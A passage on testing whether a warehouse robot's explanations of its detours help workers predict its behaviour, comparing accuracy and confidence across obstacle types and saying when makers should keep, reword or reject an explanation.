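The separate rows show why the average didn't change. Workers who read the vague explanation expected the robot to find a way round, so they did better with unfamiliar obstacles and worse when both aisles were blocked. If they were also more confident than the workers with no explanation on the trips where both aisles were blocked, the vague explanation has made them surer of a wrong prediction, and the makers should not use it even though it is true.

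To get the 80% on trips with both aisles blocked, workers only had to remember the proposed explanation, which describes what the robot does in that case. The trips with other obstacles are a better test, because workers had to apply "something was blocking" to forklifts and wet floors, which aren't in the explanation.

If accuracy rises and satisfaction doesn't, the makers should keep the explanation and try clearer wording, then test people's predictions again in case the new wording leaves out something they needed. If accuracy rises but the explanation fails the reruns, the makers should reject it, because people are probably relying on a coincidence like the one between pallets and low batteries. The makers also have to repeat the reruns whenever engineers update the robot's software, because its explanations may come from a template that stays the same while the reasons for its detours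 change.
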